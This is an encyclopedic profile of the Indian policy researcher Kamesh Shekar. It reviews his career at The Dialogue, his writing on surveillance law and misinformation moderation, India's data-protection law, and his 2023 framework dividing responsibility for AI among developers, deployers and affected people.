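# Kamesh Shekar: career and work on AI and data governance at The Dialogue, New Delhi

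## Education, early work and posts at The Dialogue

Kamesh Shekar is an Indian technology-policy researcher who works mainly on data protection and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). He has made his career at The Dialogue, a think tank in New Delhi, where he led the work on privacy and data governance and later also took on the AI work. His most ambitious paper, *Principles for Enabling Responsible AI Innovations in India* (October 2023), written with Sahiba and other colleagues, proposes a way to divide responsibility for an AI system among the developers who build it, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it or are affected by it. He has also written on online platforms and on open-source AI, meaning systems whose makers release some of the code, model weights or training data for others to use and change. Most of this work is co-authored.

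### The Dialogue and its founder

The Dialogue works on technology, law and society. Its stated vision, to "drive a progressive narrative in India's policy discourse", is broad. SCC Online's *The Dialogue*, the introduction to a column that the think tank's staff write for the Indian legal publisher, gives a more specific list of subjects: privacy, encryption, online safety, financial technology, health technology, e-commerce, online gaming and intermediary liability (when a platform must answer for what its users post). AI is not on the list, though the list is open-ended and dates from 2021 or later. By The Dialogue's own account in the same introduction, a University of Pennsylvania programme put it among ten think tanks "to watch out for" in its 2021 rankings.

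The Dialogue later created a separate research team for AI, which it calls a "vertical". The think tank is also the secretariat of the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI), which has more than 35 members, according to *Jameela Sahiba*, a Tech Policy Press profile of one of Shekar's colleagues.

Kazim Rizvi founded and directs the think tank The Dialogue. He is a lawyer, according to his Berlin Science Week speaker biography, and a regular newspaper columnist. He previously worked in the office of the politician Jay Panda and then led communications on energy policy at the British High Commission in New Delhi, according to People Matters' *Kazim Rizvi*. The page *Kazim Rizvi* from ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington, lists his appearance in a September 2025 discussion on bringing the Global South into an American AI alliance.

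### How an Indian think tank reaches policy

A think tank has no formal power over a bill and gets much of its access through public consultation. The main ministry for data protection and AI, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), publishes a draft, invites written comments and holds meetings, and anyone with an interest can take part.

India's general data-protection law went through four versions, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*. A committee of experts wrote the first, which was released for public comment in 2018. The government introduced its own bill in Parliament in 2019, then withdrew it after a parliamentary committee reported on it in December 2021. The government released a third version for comment in November 2022, and the fourth became the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the DPDP Act). Each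 new draft gave outside researchers another text to respond to. Shekar was at The Dialogue by 2022, so the last two versions appeared while he worked there.

The DPDP Rules, which fill in the working detail of the Act, are an example of how the government consults the public. MeitY released a draft in early January 2025, and the Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, announced that the public could comment through the official website MyGov until 18 February. The deadline was evidently extended, because Chandola, Ajaykumar and Tyagi (2025) give it as 5 March in *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*. All three wrote for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), another think tank in New Delhi. ORF attended a MeitY session in the city on 18 February, discussed the draft with other scholars, sent the ministry its comments and published them as a report in April.

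There were also consultations in six other cities, from Mumbai to Guwahati. MeitY received 6,915 inputs from companies, civil society groups, government departments and private citizens, and it notified the final Rules (published them with legal force) on 14 November 2025. The Press Information Bureau reports these figures in *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) and credits the comments with "a key role in shaping the final Rules". This is the government's account of its own consultation, and it does not trace any rule to a particular comment. With nearly 7,000 inputs, one institution's influence is very hard to isolate, and the fact that a researcher sent in comments is not enough to show that he shaped the law.

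Some groups contribute before a draft is published for comment. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a legal research group, sent MeitY its rule-by-rule *Comments on the Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, as many others did, but it had also helped the expert Srikrishna Committee draft the 2018 version of the bill. Think tanks also use newspaper columns and conferences. ThePrint's *More visible, vocal, India's homegrown think tanks are booming, influencing debate, policy* describes a marked rise in their visibility in both. Its leading example is the Raisina Dialogue, a conference that ORF hosts with the foreign ministry and that is separate from The Dialogue, Shekar's employer.

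### Education and first job

Shekar has a BA in social sciences and an MA in media and cultural studies from the Tata Institute of Social Sciences, a university with its main campus in Mumbai. He also completed the postgraduate programme in public policy at the Takshashila Institution, a policy school and think tank in Bengaluru. Rizvi and Sahiba, by contrast, both trained as lawyers.

Before joining The Dialogue, he was a communication associate at Dvara Research, an Indian institute that studies access to finance. The job is listed in the biography that USENIX, an American computing association, published when he spoke at its Enigma conference in 2023, and in *Kamesh Shekar*, his contributor note in the online magazine Tech Policy Press. Neither includes dates for the job or his degrees. The order of the degrees is easy enough to guess, but it is unclear whether he studied at Takshashila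 before, during or after his time at Dvara.

### Fellow and youth ambassador of the Internet Society

The Internet Society is an international non-profit that promotes an open Internet and trains people new to Internet policy. Shekar's biographies variously describe him as a fellow, former fellow or youth ambassador of the society, titles that come from two separate programmes.

The Internet Society's page *Early Career Fellowship > 2022 Fellows* lists Shekar, then a senior research associate at The Dialogue, and links to a presentation of his fellowship project. On another copy of the list, Internet Society staff filed his photograph under January 2022. An entry in a project database at ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, appears to describe the same round, running from February to June 2022 with participants from twelve countries, including India. The programme taught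 the Internet's core architecture and main policy issues, along with advocacy and practical skills.

A fellowship that ended in June 2022 is consistent with the USENIX biography, in which he "was" a fellow by 2023. The Tech Policy Press note has almost the same wording but uses "is a Fellow". Read literally, it would date from the first half of 2022. It could just as well be a later note with the wrong tense, and because it is undated, it doesn't establish his current role.

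It is unclear which year Shekar served as a Youth Ambassador of the Internet Society. Berlin Science Week gives him that title in an undated biography under a banner for its November 2024 festival. Opportunities for Youth's *Applications Open for the 2026 Internet Society Youth Ambassador Program* (2025) describes a scheme that gives 15 people aged 18 to 30 twelve months of training and advocacy each year. If the scheme worked the same way in his year, his title lapsed after twelve months, even if a biography left online still uses it. He was probably a fellow first and an ambassador afterwards, because the Berlin biography also says he leads two verticals, a position he reached only later.

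### His titles, with dates

Information about Shekar's posts at The Dialogue is scattered across biographical notes from conferences and publishers, including one from 4YFN, a start-up fair held alongside the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. The most reliable details come from the 2023 paper and from the contributor's note to a chapter he co-wrote for *Democratising AI*, a book edited by Chandola and Sarma (2026) for ORF.

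| Date | Title at The Dialogue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Senior research associate | Internet Society |
| 2023 | Lead of the privacy and data governance vertical | USENIX |
| October 2023 | Programme manager, privacy and data governance | Shekar and colleagues |
| Undated; festival banner of November 2024 | Lead of the privacy and data governance vertical and the AI vertical | Berlin Science Week |
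| Undated | Lead of both verticals | 4YFN |
| February 2026 | Associate Director for Strategy and Research; lead of both verticals | Chandola and Sarma |

The table lists both grades and roles, so it does not show six promotions. "Senior research associate", "programme manager" and "associate director" are grades, while leading a vertical is a role that someone might hold at any of them. The USENIX title and the programme manager title may well describe the same post in the same year, the first by function and the second by rank.

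It is unclear when Shekar joined The Dialogue. The earliest dated record of him there is the 2022 fellows' list, and he was already "senior" by then. He may have joined at that grade or been promoted to it.

It is also unclear when he began to lead the privacy vertical. He led it by the time of the Enigma conference, but an undated Internet Society author page, with a photograph filed under January 2023, still lists him as a senior research associate. Both could be true if he led the team as a senior research associate. The page is weak evidence, though, because its text may be older than the photograph. *Kamesh Shekar*, a contributor note in the business publication The CapTable, mentions only the privacy vertical and refers to India's "upcoming" data-protection regime. The 4YFN biography repeats the sentence almost exactly, but drops "upcoming" and adds the AI vertical. This suggests that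 the 4YFN version is later and that someone updated the standard text after the DPDP Act passed in August 2023, though this is a guess based on one deleted word.

Shekar began leading the AI vertical sometime between October 2023 and February 2026. In a footnote to the October 2023 paper, his title covers only privacy and data governance, and emerging technologies fall under Sahiba's title. By the time of the February 2026 book, he led both verticals. If the Berlin biography is as old as the November 2024 banner above it, he had taken on AI by then.

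Even the information in the February 2026 entry may be older than that date. The book grew out of a workshop in Kolkata in February 2025, and the printer's line on its cover file is dated 17 June 2025. Shekar could have supplied his note at any time between the workshop and publication, so he may have become an associate director up to a year before the book came out. The note also doesn't establish what post he held in late 2026.

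### The people he writes with

Shekar was the first and corresponding author of the 2023 paper, and Jameela Sahiba was the second author. Sahiba was then senior programme manager for emerging technologies, and the Tech Policy Press profile lists her at the same grade in the AI vertical. Shekar was a programme manager, a grade apparently junior to hers, so being first author does not show that he was in charge of her work.

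The other two authors, Bhavya Birla and Garima Saxena, were research associates at The Dialogue when the paper came out. Meemansa Agarwal, who co-wrote the ORF book's chapter on open-source AI with Shekar, was a senior research associate there, with a particular interest in the legal and policy side of AI regulation.

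## Work on privacy, data protection and online platforms

Shekar set out his views on privacy and online platforms most fully in two articles from 2022. He wrote one, on state surveillance, with a colleague at The Dialogue. The other is his own proposal for dealing with misinformation, which he presented at two conferences in 2023. There is much less evidence of his views on India's data-protection law, even though his team worked on data protection.

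### Surveillance and the interception laws

Shekar's co-author on the surveillance article was Shefali Mehta, who has a law degree. According to her ORF contributor page, she led The Dialogue's privacy vertical as a programme manager, a role Shekar later held. She had also spent a year on research and advocacy covering the 2019 data-protection bill and surveillance reform. She may have contributed as much to the article as he did, though his name comes first.

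ORF published their article, *The State of Surveillance in India*, on 17 February 2022. It opens with mass surveillance. Delhi topped a Forbes list of the most surveilled cities with about 1,827 cameras per square mile, and the city's government was planning 140,000 more. It also mentions a Home Ministry programme that recruits volunteers to report unlawful activity online. Most of the article is about targeted surveillance, in which the state intercepts a particular person's communications.

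The Indian Telegraph Act of 1885 and section 69 of the Information Technology Act, which extends similar powers to digital data, together let the central and state governments intercept, monitor and decrypt communications on grounds such as national security and public order. Shekar and Mehta argue that neither law defines these grounds, so officials can use them for purposes that Parliament never intended. The Supreme Court set some safeguards in 1996, but the technology has changed a great deal since.

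They also think the approval process for interception is a poor check, because officials of the state run it and it is mostly the state that people accuse of breaching their fundamental rights. Under rules from 2009, an agency that wants to intercept someone's messages needs the approval of the Home Secretary, or of a joint secretary if the Home Secretary is away in an emergency. Both are civil servants, and no judge or member of Parliament is involved. Parliament's control of spending also has a gap. Its Public Accounts Committee audits the government's accounts, but it cannot examine the budget of the National Technical Research Organisation, an intelligence agency, because that budget counts as a special fund.

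Shekar and Mehta use two cases to show the harm. When the government tapped the phone of the lobbyist Niira Radia, officials kept her personal conversations along with the ones relevant to their inquiry. The other case is Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. An international group of news organisations reported in 2021 that about 300 Indian numbers were on a list of targets, including those of ministers, opposition leaders, judges and journalists. Shekar and Mehta point out that Indian law permits interception on certain grounds but makes hacking an offence, and Pegasus works by hacking. The government, citing national security, declined to give the Supreme Court a detailed affidavit, and the court appointed a committee of experts.

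They propose a new legal framework with defined terms, procedural safeguards, and oversight by judges or Parliament. In support, they cite the Supreme Court's privacy judgment in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, which requires any intrusion on privacy to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. They also argue that weak surveillance law could hurt digital trade, because other countries consider how well India protects personal data when negotiating over data flows.

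In February 2022, Shekar and Mehta argued that protecting citizens' information should be treated as part of national security, in answer to the objection that limits on surveillance make the country less safe. One of their examples is a requirement in the IT Rules 2021 that messaging services be able to trace who first sent a message. They argue that this would probably compromise encryption and open weaknesses that criminals could exploit. In November, DeepStrat (2022), a think tank and consultancy, called the same objection false in its response to the Supreme Court's committee and said no data supported it.

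This is a good argument against traceability, which damages security itself. It is a much weaker argument for judicial oversight of interception. A police officer could agree with all of it and still say that a judge would take too long in a kidnapping case. Shekar and Mehta don't choose between judicial and parliamentary oversight or explain how either would handle an urgent request.

### Sorting misinformation by its reach

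Four months later, Shekar wrote about the power of platforms in *A New Process To Tackle Misinformation On Social Media* (Tech Policy Press, 28 June 2022). The article starts with the mistakes that platforms make when they moderate posts. They sometimes miss harmful material, and he cites the false claims about the US election that circulated before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. They also sometimes remove material they should have left alone, as when Facebook took down the photograph of a naked girl fleeing napalm in the Vietnam War.

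Shekar blames the review process, arguing that platforms judge posts one by one without first working out which most deserve their reviewers' time. He says platforms treat certain subjects, such as elections and health, as high-stakes, but typically don't prioritize the posts with the greatest reach within those subjects. He gives no figures for this claim, although his whole proposal depends on it.

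Platforms already use data about their users to rank what each person sees. Shekar proposes that they use similar data to make decisions about particular posts and accounts, in what he calls a "prevalence-based gradation process". Researchers call such decisions "hard" moderation, as opposed to "soft" moderation, which covers recommendation and design choices.

A platform would take its high-stakes posts and sort them into six buckets, using data such as the author's followers and the post's likes and shares. The bucket would then decide whether reviewers check the post and what happens if it turns out to be false. The 2022 article numbers the buckets, and the Internet Governance Forum's *A New Process to Tackle Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), a description of a later session on the same idea, gives them names. Put together, the scheme looks like this:

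| Bucket | Reach of the post | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Severely high | Checks the post; if it is false, responds differently from bucket 2, presumably more harshly |
| 2 | Very high | Checks the post; if it is false, acts more severely than in bucket 3 |
| 3 | High | Checks the post; if it is false, labels and masks it and stops people from sharing it |
| 4 to 6 | Could become high, very high or severely high | Keeps the post on "high alert" |

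Shekar does not specify what the harsher penalties should be. He thinks platforms rely too heavily on removing posts, blocking accounts and adding warning labels, whatever they are trying to achieve. He wants them to work with others involved in policy to develop a wider set of responses and a manual on when to use each one. He also wants them to count emotional and reputational harm as well as harm to people's health or finances.

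Shekar calls the checks "ex ante", or in advance, meaning that platforms should act before a post does harm and that their responsibility to check it grows with its reach. The term is a little confusing because it usually refers to screening posts before they appear or before any user complains. Shekar rejects screening nearly everything before publication as impractical and a disproportionate limit on free expression.

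A post normally has to spread before it can reach the top buckets, and by then many people have read it. Follower counts help somewhat because a platform knows them before the post goes up, unlike likes and shares. The alert for buckets 4 to 6 looks like an attempt to deal with the rest of the problem, but Shekar doesn't say what a reviewer should do with a post on alert or how many shares would move it up.

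He also acknowledges that platforms might exempt favoured users from moderation, that the process might silence dissent and under-represented groups, and that someone would have to decide how much user data platforms may use in it. The last issue is awkward for him as a privacy researcher, because he is asking platforms to find a further use for that data.

His largest concession, early in the article, is that the process may be no better at removing misinformation, because whether a post is misleading depends so much on its context. He claims a fairly modest benefit, that reviewers would have more time to look into the posts that matter most. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

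Shekar also doesn't call for a new law. He addresses the platforms directly and doesn't discuss when courts should hold them liable for users' posts, or whether a platform that skips the checks should lose any legal protection.

He presented the proposal at the Enigma conference on 25 January 2023. USENIX's *Enigma 2023 Conference Program* (2023) lists his half-hour talk last in the session "But ... I Saw It on the Internet". The law professor Eric Goldman opened the session by criticising misguided attempts to "fix" the Internet through regulation. The computer scientist Eric Zeng then presented research on misleading online advertisements.

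In the slides *A New Process To Tackle Misinformation On Social Media*, Shekar (2023) keeps the 2022 argument and adds that the process shouldn't cost platforms much, because they already collect data on reach. This is probably right about the sorting, but it leaves out the people who would have to check the posts, and they could easily cost more. The slides also include a stage headed "Decision Communication", apparently for telling users what the platform has decided.

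Later in 2023 he prepared a session on the proposal for the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' annual meeting on Internet policy. Much of the session description repeats the 2022 article word for word, including the concession about context, and it adds no trial results or thresholds. The session page also lists Rizvi, Sahiba and Shruti Shreya of The Dialogue, and Pranav Tiwari of the Internet Society. It describes Shekar as a "2023 Youth Ambassador" of the Internet Society; his other biographies don't give the year of this role.

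### The data-protection law

When the government withdrew its 2019 data-protection bill in August 2022, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said it would have burdened start-ups (Inc42, *Burden Of Data Protection Bill Would Have Hurt Startups*). He also said its drafters had designed it in 2018 for the limited purpose of privacy. In November, by contrast, Deccan Herald's *Glaring gaps, missing pieces in draft data protection bill* (2022) criticised the replacement draft for failing to protect citizens from intrusion by either the state or private companies.

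The law that followed, the DPDP Act of 2023, places most of its duties on the "data fiduciary", meaning whoever decides why and how to process someone's personal data, such as a company, hospital or government department. The Act covers digital data, including digitised paper records, and applies abroad when a business offers goods or services to people in India. A fiduciary normally needs a lawful purpose and the person's consent. It must keep the data accurate and secure, and delete it once the purpose is met. It does not need consent for certain "legitimate uses", such as when a person volunteers the data or the state needs it to issue a licence or pay a benefit, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (2023).

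The government can also exempt its own agencies from the Act under section 17, on grounds as broad as national security and public order. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *AI, Surveillance and Privacy in India* criticises this power, the lack of real safeguards on surveillance, and the regulator's limited independence.

The Rules, as notified in November 2025, bring the system into force in stages. The provisions on the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act, took effect at once. Registration of consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw consent, starts after a year, and most duties on fiduciaries start after eighteen months, in May 2027.

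In February 2022, Shekar and Mehta had criticised similar "wide exemptions" for government agencies in the 2021 version of the bill, saying that these, like the traceability rule, weakened citizens' privacy. Parliament kept a broad exemption, which is now part of a legal challenge. On 12 March 2026, the Supreme Court issued a notice that requires the government to respond but does not decide the merits. Digital Watch's *India AI governance faces court, privacy and cyber pressures* lists the other concerns: the Act has no exemption for journalism, the government controls appointments to the Board, and penalties for a data breach go to the government, while victims get no compensation.

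Shekar's 2022 article with Mehta was about an earlier text, so it is unclear how far his criticism carried over to the Act itself. He discussed the Act with Hendrix on a Tech Policy Press podcast, in *Assessing India's Digital Personal Data Protection Bill*. The other guests were Aditi Agrawal, an independent technology journalist, and Prateek Waghre, policy director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights.

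It is also unclear whether Shekar submitted comments in his own name on the 2022 draft or the 2025 Rules. Any submission from The Dialogue would represent the institution, and his position as head of the privacy vertical would not by itself show that he wrote it or agreed with every point.

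## The 2023 framework for sharing responsibility for AI

The DPDP Act places most of its duties on one party, the data fiduciary. In October 2023, two months after Parliament passed the Act, Shekar, Sahiba, Birla and Saxena proposed spreading duties for AI across more parties. Their 70-page paper is on the website of GigaNet, an academic network for Internet governance research. The paper's pages are marked "For internal consumption | Not for Circulation", so the public copy may be a late draft.

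Four outside experts reviewed the framework: Reggie Townsend, who leads the data ethics practice at the software company SAS; Mitisha Gaur, a former AI researcher at Italy's data-protection authority; Archana Gulati, a retired civil servant who specialises in telecoms and competition; and Ingrid Soares, a lawyer at the Brazilian firm Mattos Filho.

### The gas cylinder

Shekar and colleagues compare an AI system to a cylinder of cooking gas. The manufacturer may take every precaution, but someone can still mishandle the cylinder at home and cause an accident. Similarly, a developer may manage risk carefully, but the system can still do damage if a deployer misuses it or the people it affects don't understand it. Shekar and colleagues ask whether developers can answer for what deployers do, and whether holding developers to account is enough.

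The comparison fits a person typing questions into a chatbot, but not a loan applicant whose bank uses AI to reject her, because she never uses the system and so can't mishandle it. The paper's term "impact population" covers both, which causes a problem later, when the paper assigns duties to that group.

### Impact and harm

In the paper, an impact is something measurable in a system's output, such as its rate of wrong predictions or a difference in error rates between groups. A harm is the resulting injury to a person. For example, a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men has an impact, which leads to harm when a company relies on the ranking and turns a woman down.

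The distinction is meant to clarify who is responsible for what. Developers can measure and reduce errors, while deployers decide whether to act on the output. Shekar and colleagues add that ordinary users of generative AI can also cause harm, for instance by passing on a chatbot's false answer. They want developers to choose measurements that reflect real injuries as closely as possible, since a system can score well on a badly chosen test and still hurt people.

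This works well for predictions, but less well for copyright and privacy, where harm may occur without a deployer. For example, a developer who trains a model on a book without permission may infringe copyright before anyone buys the system. The paper lists this as a fault at the developer's data stage.

### The seven stages

The paper's AI lifecycle has seven stages, adapted from versions by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and NIST, the US standards agency. Developers are responsible for the first five:

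1. **Planning and design.** Executives, product managers and compliance experts set the system's goals and consider its legal and ethical limits.
2. **Data.** Data scientists and engineers gather, clean and document the data.
3. **Model building.** Engineers and domain experts choose an algorithm and train the model.
4. **Verification and validation.** Data scientists test the model on measures such as accuracy, and return to the data or the algorithm if it falls short.
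5. **Deployment and operationalisation.** Engineers pilot the system, check that it complies with regulation and put it into production.

Deployers take over at the sixth stage, "actual operationalisation", when a hospital, school, police force, employer or bank buys the system and builds it into its decisions or services. In the seventh stage, "direct usage", which some systems never reach, members of the public use the system themselves.

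The handover between the fifth and sixth stages is important because control passes from the seller to the buyer. A company that builds a system for its own use has to follow both sets of principles. The deployer's employee who operates the system is called an "AI user" in a footnote and has no separate set of principles.

### Five problems and their causes

Shekar and colleagues trace five problems through these stages. The table gives one or two of the causes they list for each group.

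| Problem | Developers | Deployers | Impact population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Train on data that under-represent a group | Use a tool that predicts reoffending to set the length of a sentence | None listed |
| False predictions | Train on police records that carry old prejudices | Trust the output blindly | None listed |
| Copyright infringement | Train on protected books and articles | Buy a system without checking its training data | Reuse text without credit because the system shows no source |
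| Privacy infringement | Use training data for a new purpose | Record every passer-by with facial-recognition cameras | Type confidential information into a chatbot, as a Samsung employee did |
| Information disorder (false or misleading information) | Build in too few safeguards | Serve too many people to check what spreads | Feed the system falsehoods or share its false answers |

They chose these five because reported cases clustered around them at a "slightly higher" rate. For this they cite a 2020 study for the European Parliament and India's crime statistics for 2021, but they give no counts. They found the causes through what they call a "meta-analytic literature review" but don't describe how they searched or what they left out, and many footnotes cite news reports and blog posts. The tables are best read as a list of things that can go wrong, since they can't show which causes are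 common.

The framework's choice of five problems also narrows its scope. *Towards Responsible #AIforAll* (2020), a draft from the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, separates direct impacts on people subject to a particular system from indirect impacts on society, such as job losses from automation. Most of the five problems concern direct impacts, and job losses are not among them.

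### The school-dropout example

One case in the paper's table on exclusion begins with the developer's choice and ends with the deployer's decision. In the model-building stage, a developer creates a tool to predict which students will drop out of school and uses race directly as a predictor. The tool's results then differ widely by race. This difference counts as an impact because anyone with the predictions and the students' records can measure it.

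The harm occurs at the sixth stage, when schools in the United States use the tool to decide which students should study maths and science. Black students are harmed most. Shekar and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, saying that nobody notices the error because the predictions match what school staff already believe.

Another item in the same table, "deployment bias", seems to me a better diagnosis. It means using a system for a purpose other than the one it was built for. A student's risk of dropping out is a poor measure of her ability in maths. If that is right, removing race from the model would not fully excuse the school, because it would still be using the model for the wrong purpose.

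To support the case, the paper cites a study of dropout in New York City for the model and an *Education Week* article for its use in schools. It's unclear whether the two sources describe the same tool.

Under the framework, the developer should have compared results across groups before release and warned schools about any known problems. The school should have monitored its decisions by group, let staff overrule the tool and given students a person to complain to. Permission to overrule may not be enough. In another case from the table, hospital software confused a patient's medical history with her dog's, and she was denied pain medication because doctors were afraid to override it. Shekar and colleagues conclude that staff need protection and incentives to overrule software.

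### The principles for each group

Most of the principles come from existing frameworks. The paper names 18 frameworks from governments and international bodies, starting with NITI Aayog's 2018 national AI strategy, and also draws on companies' principles. Among Indian sources, it relies most on NITI Aayog's later papers on responsible AI. National Bureau of Asian Research (2025) traces the concern with responsible AI from the 2018 strategy to India's 2025 report on AI governance guidelines.

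| Group and stage | Principles |
|---|---|
| Developers: planning and design | Human involvement, fairness, accuracy, transparency and explainability, governance, knowledge of the law, awareness of side effects |
| Developers: data | Quality and diversity, fairness, provenance, transparency and explainability, governance, veracity, security, data protection, intellectual property |
| Developers: model building | Future-proofing, alignment, fairness, explainability, governance, privacy by design, human-AI interaction, safety, intellectual property |
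| Developers: verification and deployment (the same list for both) | Human involvement, impact assessment, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, governance, accuracy, awareness |
| Deployers | Human involvement, impact assessment, accessibility, transparency and explainability, governance, fairness, human autonomy, data security, data protection, capacity |
| Impact population | Awareness, upskilling, responsibility |

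The same principle can require different things from different groups. Accountability for a developer may mean better internal processes and supervision by the board, while for a deployer it may mean being open and answerable to the people its decisions affect.

**Developers.** At the planning stage, developers should consult the people a system will affect and check the idea against a "fairness index". The index, which has no scoring method, covers whether the system is relevant to those people, serves different groups among them, can work where power is unequal, and might discriminate. Developers should also set acceptable error rates in advance. Before release, they should try "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and write a guide for deployers on the problems that testing revealed.

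Shekar and colleagues' most definite recommendation is that public bodies use AI models that are explainable by design when the models inform decisions about people's liberty, for example by predicting reoffending. They reject an opaque model with an explanation added afterwards, because natural justice in administrative law requires officials to give reasons to the people they decide about. This rule would exclude some systems, which few of the other principles would clearly do.

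In the table, "alignment" means training a model so that its outputs follow human intentions and values, mainly by having people rate its answers. The paper advises starting early because alignment takes a lot of labour and computing power. But its table on information disorder warns that users can feed falsehoods into this feedback. Developers therefore have to protect the method meant to make the model safe, and the paper says little about how.

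Under the framework, a deployer should check a seller's security record before buying, audit the system regularly and keep a register of its data flows and risks. If the system causes harm, the deployer should remedy the harm, which may include paying compensation.

Shekar and colleagues say people in the "impact population" should learn that AI outputs can be false, avoid sharing sensitive information, and check several credible sources before passing on a claim, especially one that suits their own views. They also want people to keep up with AI through research papers, conferences and webinars. That is a lot to ask of someone who uses a chatbot to fill in a form, though the paper describes help from companies and the state as "essential" for both awareness and upskilling.

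The paper acknowledges that some of the principles conflict. A more diverse dataset may contain more copyrighted work, and some privacy techniques reduce the influence of under-represented groups on a model. Under the framework, developers should "confront" these trade-offs, but it gives no rule for deciding which principle should take priority.

### What the government would do

The government's first job is to coordinate its regulators. Some laws, such as those on data protection, copyright and consumer protection, apply to AI in every sector. Others apply only to certain industries. For example, an AI payments service may need authorisation from the Reserve Bank of India, and a tool for comparing insurance policies may need approval from the insurance regulator. If regulators interpret the principles differently, companies face conflicting rules and may look for the most lenient regulator.

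Shekar and colleagues would start with a common definition of AI, then remove overlaps between laws and let each regulator adapt the principles to its sector. They consider a single AI law ideal in the long term. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) drew on 17 interviews and wider discussions, and found broad agreement among government, industry and civil society that India didn't need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. That view is closer to Shekar and colleagues' short-term plan than to their long-term one.

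The paper suggests that India also promote the approach abroad through four venues: the Global Partnership on AI, which India chaired in 2023; the Quad, its grouping with Australia, Japan and the United States; UNESCO, whose 193 members had adopted an agreement on AI ethics; and the OECD Development Centre. Countries could adapt the principles within limits, and would try to pursue safety, cooperation and growth without sacrificing any of them.

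Public-private collaboration would rely on market incentives. Independent auditors would check developers and deployers against their principles, and the government or an authorised body would accredit them for a small fee. Accreditation would give a company an advantage over its competitors. This might work when a bank is choosing between two suppliers, but it is less likely to help a person whose bank, school or police force has already chosen an AI system for her.

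The paper doesn't specify who would coordinate the framework. In a draft, NITI Aayog had already proposed an oversight body that would harmonise policy across sectoral regulators and represent India in international talks.

### How new the approach is

Shekar and colleagues say that most work on managing AI risk addresses only developers. Their main citation for this is a web page from the Wharton business school. In a footnote, they acknowledge that NIST's risk framework and the EU AI Act, then a draft, discuss several kinds of actor.

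Their own survey of other countries weakens the claim further. They describe a Brazilian bill with duties for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and OECD recommendations for everyone involved in developing, deploying and using it. Yet they conclude that the burden falls overwhelmingly on developers. In November 2024, Mohanty and Sahu called separate obligations for developers and deployers the "de facto approach".

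The stage-by-stage map and the duties for the impact population are the more original parts. They also have the least support in earlier frameworks since, according to the paper, its principles for deployers and the impact population in particular draw on its own research.

The framework was not trialled. The paper calls its operational steps "indicative" and says each principle would need its own study. It cites an IBM survey in which about 80% of chief executives were willing to build AI ethics into their business, but fewer than a quarter of the organisations had put the principles into practice. The survey is good evidence of a gap between principle and practice, but it doesn't show that a longer and better-organised list would close that gap.

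Shekar was rapporteur for a related practical session at the 2023 Internet Governance Forum, with moderators from The Dialogue and Open Loop, a Meta policy programme. The session drew on participants' experience of applying human-centred AI principles but did not test the seven-stage framework.

### Who is liable

If a developer, a school and a student all have duties, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. *Why India needs an AI Handler now* (The Week, 2026), an opinion article about AI governance in general, warns that accountability becomes diffuse when no human is clearly responsible.

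Under the paper's principle of "distributed accountability", governments should recognise that responsibilities and liabilities vary with the impact and harm each group could cause. *Accountability by design*, a Siasat Daily report on an Indian panel discussion, describes a similar division, in which developers are responsible for design and data quality and deployers for how they use a system in context.

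The framework is a sensible description of who should do what, but it isn't enough to settle a lawsuit. In the dropout case, the developer and the school both broke the principles, yet the paper gives no way to divide the compensation between them and leaves open whether breaking a principle creates legal liability. Indian law was little help in 2024, when several experts told Mohanty and Sahu that it needed a significant update on the question.

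The duties of affected people give little basis for blaming them for exclusion or false predictions. The paper lists no causes on their side for either problem, and their duties apply at the stage of direct usage. The rejected loan applicant therefore has no obvious duty that the bank could accuse her of breaking. Responsibility is less clearly divided for the other three problems. The tables on copyright and privacy list a missing complaints channel among the impact population's causes, although the deployer failed to provide one. A company could use such wording to shift blame onto its users.

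I think the framework would be safer if it treated the public's "duties" as advice and kept legal responsibility with developers and deployers, because the public has little control over these systems. A study from IIT Madras, an engineering university in Chennai, found that people affected by AI systems have little or no say in their development. The paper's proposal to consult them at the planning stage addresses this.

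### Later versions

Shekar and Sahiba (2023) had introduced the approach to business readers in September, in an article on the CFO India website that linked it to the G20 declaration agreed in New Delhi that month. The October paper seems to have no revised edition and no published outside critique.

The framework's structure survived in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, a later report by The Dialogue that Shekar wrote with Rama Veda Shree, Sahiba and Bhoomika Agarwal. According to Sahiba (2024), in *Navigating the AI Horizon*, the report reduces the principles to nine and applies them to finance and healthcare. It keeps the three roles for government, but its groups are developers, deployers and "end-users". "End-users" fits the public's duties better than "impact population" did, though it can leave out patients or borrowers affected by a system they never use.

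## AI adoption, open-source models and assessment tools, 2024 to 2026

After the 2023 paper, Shekar co-wrote a report on adopting AI in finance and healthcare and a book chapter on open-source models. The Dialogue helped the Indian state of Telangana build a tool for scoring AI systems. Shekar moderated a panel that opened with a speech promoting the tool.

### Trustworthy AI in finance and healthcare

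*Towards Trustworthy AI*, the report that kept the 2023 framework's structure, had come out by 8 March 2024, when Sahiba published her summary of it. She lists four authors, with Rama Veda Shree first and Shekar last.

The team reviewed existing AI regulations and drew nine principles from them: transparency and explainability, accountability, fairness, reliability and safety, human autonomy, privacy, social and environmental sustainability, governance and oversight, and contestability (people's ability to challenge a decision). The 2023 framework had no separate headings for sustainability or contestability.

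The report then suggests technical and non-technical ways to apply the principles in each sector. Sahiba gives these for transparency and explainability:

| Sector | Technical measures | Non-technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Documentation, audits, choice of model | Compliance with regulation, ethics committees, education for users |
| Healthcare | Interpretable systems, third-party audits, user-friendly interfaces | Work with experts, informed consent, training for health workers and students |

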